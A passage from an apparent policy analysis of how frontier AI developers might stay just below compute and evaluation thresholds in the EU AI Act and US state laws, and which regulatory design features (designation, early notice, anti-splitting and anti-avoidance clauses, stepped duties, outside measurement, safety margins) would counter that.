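In the earlier worked example, designating half of the developers that stopped short lowered the upper end of their range from 1.63 to 1.44 times the threshold. Designating one in ten would lower it only to about 1.60. The power to designate therefore deters avoidance roughly in proportion to how often officials use it. The Commission used a similar power against Apple's iPadOS, but Britain's accounts panel went a decade without using its broadest power against creative compliance.

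The Commission also has to find out about the model. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts now supports the AI Office, which also runs a whistleblower tool. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain to the office about its provider, according to Mondaq, and the office can evaluate the model itself if the provider's answers are insufficient. A provider that ignores a request for information can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its global turnover.

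Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. The Commission does not appear to have published one, or to have designated any model below the threshold. A list would make avoidance easier to detect, because competitors and researchers could see which capable models were missing from it.

Providers above the line can contest the presumption, and a quick procedure for this would give developers of harmless models less reason to shrink them. If it cut the expected cost of crossing from $5 million to $1 million, developers would stop at the line only if they otherwise wanted to use up to 1.27 times that much compute. The main drawback of this flexibility is that developers have less certainty. A developer at 5 × 10^24 FLOP cannot rule out designation, and once designated, it must wait six months and have new reasons before it can ask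 the Commission to reassess.

### Notice before training

The EU's two-week notice period can start before a model crosses the threshold, when the provider learns that it will. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that developers usually know this one to three weeks before the final pretraining run. They recommend an initial notice when the developer commits its chips, a fuller one after training and another when the model is final.

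Early notice leaves a dated record of the developer's plan. If a developer announces a run of 1.1 × 10^25 and later reports 9 × 10^24, the Commission can ask whether it trained less or dropped something from the count. But a developer that plans 0.99 × 10^25 from the start doesn't have to notify anyone, so the rule mainly catches late changes. California and New York have the same weakness, because their definition of a frontier developer depends on the size of the run it intends to train.

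A lower threshold that triggers only a short notice would help. Suppose developers had to send the Commission their plan for any run above 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and preparing it cost $50,000. By the worked example's arithmetic, only developers that wanted runs up to 1.08 times this lower threshold would shrink them to avoid it. The Commission would then have the plans for almost every run near 10^25 FLOP.

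No study from another field tests this idea directly. The closest evidence comes from the Chinese research programme, where officials could audit every firm that applied. Early notices would also give officials more paperwork about models that do not yet exist, and Erben and colleagues concede that such notices may reveal little about risk.

### Clauses against splitting

The American revenue test includes a developer's affiliates, so a company that earns $600 million gains nothing by moving its model development to a subsidiary with no sales. But affiliate clauses usually depend on control, which British advisers exploited by designing 50-50 joint ventures. Two large companies that each owned half of an AI developer could likewise claim that neither controlled it. Adding up affiliates' revenue also doesn't stop a company from splitting a model.

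Article 13 of the DMA, the law behind the Apple cases, bans splitting more directly. It covers division by contractual, commercial, technical or other means, and the European Commission can still designate a platform that tries it. The AI Act has no equivalent for general-purpose models. The Commission says in a Q&A that different stages of a model's development do not count as different models, so a developer can't treat pretraining and fine-tuning as two models, but this does not cover two models trained side by side.

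The Commission has been stricter about high-risk AI systems, such as tools for screening job applicants. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* describes draft guidelines from 2026 under which several systems count as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. If the Commission applied the same reasoning to models behind a single interface, the paired models would total 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and cross the threshold. But many products send easy questions to a small model simply to save money. A rule that added up every model in a product would catch these products too, unless it also required intent to avoid the threshold.

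American law on cash deposits uses an intent test. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and a customer who splits a deposit to prevent the report commits a crime. The law punishes the avoidance itself, so it applies even if the money is legal. It can be harsh, as when the Internal Revenue Service seized money from small businesses whose cash came from ordinary sales. In 2014 the agency said it would generally stop pursuing such cases. An AI rule would affect fewer people, since few companies train models near 10^25 operations, but officials would still need internal messages or planning documents to prove intent.

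A developer can also split work by starting from an existing model. According to Pistillo and colleagues, California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. The EU instead uses one-third of the original model's compute. A fixed number is easier to apply when the developer modifying a model doesn't know that original total, but it gives developers another threshold to stop just below.

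### A general anti-avoidance rule

Tax authorities in several countries can disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid tax. None of the AI statutes compared here gives a regulator an equivalent power. The closest provision is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice, under which signatories agree to interpret the measures in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. This guides how signatories carry out their duties, but it doesn't bring a model under those duties.

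Such a clause could let the Commission ignore any step a developer took mainly to stay below the threshold. The Commission could then combine the paired models, or count a late round of fine-tuning that the developer had recorded as a separate research project. In principle, the clause covers all five responses, as well as ones lawmakers have not thought of.

The record in other fields is mixed. Advisers redesigned their tax schemes around the British courts' rulings, and some treated the accounting regulators' examples as new rules.

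Britain's general anti-abuse rule of 2013 protects ordinary tax planning by applying only to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. Under that test, a developer could probably defend its paired models, since specialised models are a normal engineering choice. A broader test would catch them but leave developers less sure what the law allowed. The Commission could reduce that uncertainty by answering questions before training starts, although each answer would also show other developers where the limit is.

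### Duties that rise in steps

Lawmakers can weaken the incentive to stay just below a threshold by spreading duties across several thresholds, as the EU does with its two compute thresholds and American states do with their revenue test. The think tank ICFG has proposed a third, higher EU threshold for models presumed to pose "severe systemic risk", with requirements that would apply during training.

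The table shows the effect of smaller steps by comparing a single $5 million package of duties at 10^25 with five $1 million packages, at one, two, three, four and five times that level. The example again assumes that developers plan 20 models a year in each tenfold range of compute.

| | One line | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Models a year that stop short of a line | About 4 | About 7 |
| Largest cut in compute | 39% | 21% |
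| Cost of the duties that these developers avoid | About $21 million | About $7 million |
| Cost of the duties that developers planning one to five times 10^25 still bear | About $49 million | About $22 million |

With five steps, more developers stop short somewhere, but each cuts less compute and avoids only one package of duties. However, as the last row shows, developers of models a little above 10^25 now have only a fifth of the duties, so much of the avoidance disappears because the law requires less of them. Lawmakers could place the steps below 10^25 and keep the full set of duties at 10^25, but smaller developers would then have some duties too.

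Pakistan's tax reform supports the idea that phasing in obligations reduces bunching, since bunching disappeared when wage earners could choose a schedule without notches. But a tax rate can rise smoothly, whereas a developer either secures a model against theft or doesn't, so phasing in suits paperwork and testing requirements better than security requirements.

### Triggers based on the company

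Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 that rules for the most advanced AI should apply to companies, not to individual models. One possible trigger is a company's yearly spending on AI research and development. A company above the spending threshold would have duties for everything it builds, so it would gain nothing by trimming one model, distilling a large model into a small one or training two side by side. It would also gain nothing by recording a fine-tuning run as research, because research and development would both count.

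Companies could still try to avoid a spending threshold. Chinese firms relabelled other administrative costs as research to reach one, and an AI company could relabel research as administrative costs to stay below one. It could also pay another firm to do some of the work, as French employers did with subcontractors. But total spending appears in audited accounts and on suppliers' invoices, which gives officials outside records to compare.

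A company trigger covers a large company's harmless projects but misses a small company that fine-tunes an open model until it becomes dangerous. Similarly, under the revenue test in the three American states, a new laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has little revenue can train at 10^27 operations without counting as a large frontier developer.

The American tests apply together, so a developer that stays below either threshold escapes the heavier duties. Nvidia took advantage of the same structure when it lowered only the A800's transfer rate. SB 1047's compute and cost tests also applied together. If chip prices had fallen far enough, a developer could have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations for less than $100 million and stayed outside the law without trying to avoid it. If lawmakers joined the tests with "or", a developer would have to stay below both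 thresholds, but the rule would cover many more companies.

### Outside measurement

Outside measurement has the best evidence of any design feature for resisting avoidance, from New York's exams and China's automatic pollution monitors. For AI, outsiders could check both the compute count and the tests.

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report compute twice, once from chip records and once from the model's size and training data. When outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the two estimates can differ by a factor of up to two, which is too much to settle a case near the threshold. With full records they can agree much more closely. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a simple formula based on size and training data gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 per cent. The detailed calculation is a fuller version of the same method,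 so an estimate from chip records could differ by more.

The same study suggests investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. This would flag efficient developers as well as dishonest ones, but officials could then ask for records. To find unreported runs, regulators could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers and keep a register of big computing clusters. Erben and colleagues doubt that the AI Act gives regulators the authority to do either.

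For tests, the independent audits in Illinois will start in 2028. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators and for an antitrust waiver to let companies coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that Europe had written much of this into law a year earlier. The EU is still settling how outside evaluation should work. The AI Office has published the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a workshop report on evaluators' qualifications and independence. In the Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office asks experts for advice on embedded evaluations, in which outsiders work inside the developer.

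An evaluator paid by the developer may have the same conflict of interest as the firms that ran China's pollution monitors. A regulator could assign evaluators and pay them from a common fund, but this would require a larger staff and give more people access to confidential models.

### A margin below an evaluation trigger

A developer can make a test result harder to manipulate by acting before the score reaches the danger level. Measure 4.1 of the EU's code asks signatories to include a safety margin that allows for uncertainty in their assessments. For example, a company that considers a model dangerous if it can solve 50 per cent of a set of hacking exercises might add safeguards at 41 per cent.

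In the earlier example, a model with a true success rate of 55 per cent had about an even chance of scoring below 50 at least once in five tests. Its chance of scoring 40 or lower at least once is only about 1 per cent, so repeating the test until it gives a convenient result no longer works. But the margin causes more false alarms. A model that really solves 44 per cent of exercises would set off the safeguards about three times in four. With 400 exercises and a trigger at 181, it would do so only about one time in three, so the margin also gives the company a reason to run larger tests.

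A margin does little against weak testing effort. If poor scaffolding cuts a model's score from 55 to 30, the model passes with or without the margin. The code partly addresses this by requiring further, lighter tests at set points, which signatories can define by training compute, development stage or the amount of compute available when the model answers. A margin also creates a new target, since a developer that wants to avoid the safeguards now needs a score of 40 instead of 49.

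### The dispute over 10^25

When a threshold stays fixed for a long time, advisers can perfect ways around it, as they did during the four decades of the 90 per cent lease test. The AI Act requires the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold but sets no timetable. According to the Act's preamble, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, officials should supplement the threshold with benchmarks and adjust it as algorithms and hardware improve.

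France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and other experts supported revising it and letting providers contest the classification. In an internal note in February 2026, the Commission listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but moved work on the systemic-risk criteria down the list, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission had still not committed to a change. The threshold was still 10^25 in the Act's text of 27 July.

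The case for a higher threshold starts from the purpose of the Act's systemic-risk duties, which target capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In their published statement, they warned that hundreds of models might soon pass 10^25, and asked the Commission to update the threshold, create a quick way to contest the presumption or limit enforcement to risks specific to the frontier. Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26 because they thought the existing threshold would catch older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They also argued that the AI Office could not evaluate so many models thoroughly, and suggested focusing on the 10 to 20 most advanced.

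Some of the numbers behind this case are weak. Erben and colleagues' forecasts for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models above the threshold. In June 2025, Epoch AI could confidently identify only 33. The total has probably grown a lot since, but a few companies account for most of it, and the Act does not require the AI Office to test every model itself.

Supporters of a stable threshold can argue that companies need predictability, because they choose chips and budgets months before a training run and some have already built safety teams to meet the duties. Better algorithms also weaken the case for raising the threshold. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP today can do what once took 10^26, a regulator that wants to cover a given level of ability should lower it. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator needs a rising threshold to study only the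 newest models, but a falling one to cover every model with a certain ability. The Act points toward the first aim, because it defines the risk by comparison with the most advanced models.

A higher line could also miss some of those models. The experts who drafted the safety chapter named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as models with systemic risk. Epoch AI had no figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its range for Claude Opus 4 included 10^26. With a line at 10^26, the Commission might have had to argue over whether it covered the models the duties were meant for.

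Erben and colleagues propose either reviewing the threshold twice a year or keeping it at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. With Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be about 5 × 10^25, and if the largest run grew fivefold in a year, it would rise to 2.5 × 10^26. A moving threshold would be harder to aim just below, but it would also make planning harder for honest developers. A model trained with 10^26 would be covered this year but might not be next year, so its developer would have a reason to delay the release.

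Developers can also avoid a threshold by timing releases around a change to it. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, reports that most high-risk systems that reach the market before December 2027 need not comply unless their providers change them significantly. Critics fear that companies will rush risky systems to market before then. Announcing a future cut to a compute threshold could cause a similar rush if existing models were exempt, while an expected increase would encourage developers to wait. Short notice reduces both problems but gives companies less time to prepare.

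*ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) argues that the EU has already shown it can adapt, because legislators added duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations and left the details to a code of practice. A code is easier to revise than a statute. The Commission can also change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, so the need for a new law doesn't explain the delay since 2025.

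### What raising the line would do

Raising the line moves the point where developers have a reason to stop short. In the worked example, moving the EU's line to 10^26 would free the developers of about four models a year to train as they wished. But developers that wanted to use between 1 and 1.19 times 10^26 would now stop below the new line, affecting between one and two models a year. These models would be ten times as large as those kept just below the current line, and probably more capable.

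Raising the threshold would lead fewer developers to hold back to stay below it, but it would also exempt about 16 models a year whose developers had crossed the old threshold and complied. Reducing avoidance would therefore be a poor reason to raise the threshold, since most of the effect on safety would come from the newly exempt models.

Moving the line to 10^26 would align it with the American one, so a company that sells in both markets would take on both sets of duties at once. If that doubled the cost of crossing to $10 million, developers that wanted to use up to 1.27 × 10^26 operations would stay below the line, compared with 1.19 × 10^26 at the lower cost. A single line would simplify compliance but strengthen the incentive to stay below it.

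### The regimes compared

The table shows how well these features stop each of the five responses. "Covered" means a clause stops the response in an ordinary case. "Partly covered" means a clause stops only some versions of it, or works only if officials choose to act. "Open" means no clause stops it. The entries are based on the text of each rule because regulators have enforced very few of these clauses so far.

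| Regime | Smaller model | Narrower count | Splitting | Relabelling | Test choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Partly covered: designation below the line (Article 51(1)(b), Annex XIII) | Partly covered: guidelines count all compute that adds to capabilities, but exempt public synthetic data and teacher models | Partly covered: stages of development are one model; side-by-side models need designation | Covered for released models: the presumption depends on compute (Article 51(2)); in-house research is disputed | Partly covered: the AI Office can evaluate a model itself (Article 92) |
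| California SB 53 | Open: no power below 10^26 (definition of frontier model) | Partly covered: the definition includes later fine-tuning, but does not mention synthetic data | Partly covered: affiliates' revenue counts together; nothing joins separate models | Partly covered: status depends on the intended run, but developers word their own frameworks | Open: developers must publish their method, but the law sets no test or score |
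| New York RAISE Act | Open: the 2026 amendment removed the distillation clause | Partly covered: same definition as California | Partly covered: affiliate clause only | Partly covered: as in California, with penalties for departing from a framework | Open: no required test or score |
| Illinois SB 315 | Open: same definition as California | Partly covered: same definition as California | Partly covered: affiliate clause only | Partly covered: as in California, with a yearly audit from 2028 | Partly covered from 2028: independent audit, but developers set their own thresholds |
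| Developers' frameworks | Partly covered: capability triggers apply at any size, but some promises cover only frontier models | Partly covered: Anthropic's fourfold test uses effective compute, which includes better methods | Partly covered: Anthropic measures from the last fully assessed model | Open: developers interpret their own terms | Open: developers choose the tests; signatories of the EU code must add a safety margin (Measure 4.1) |
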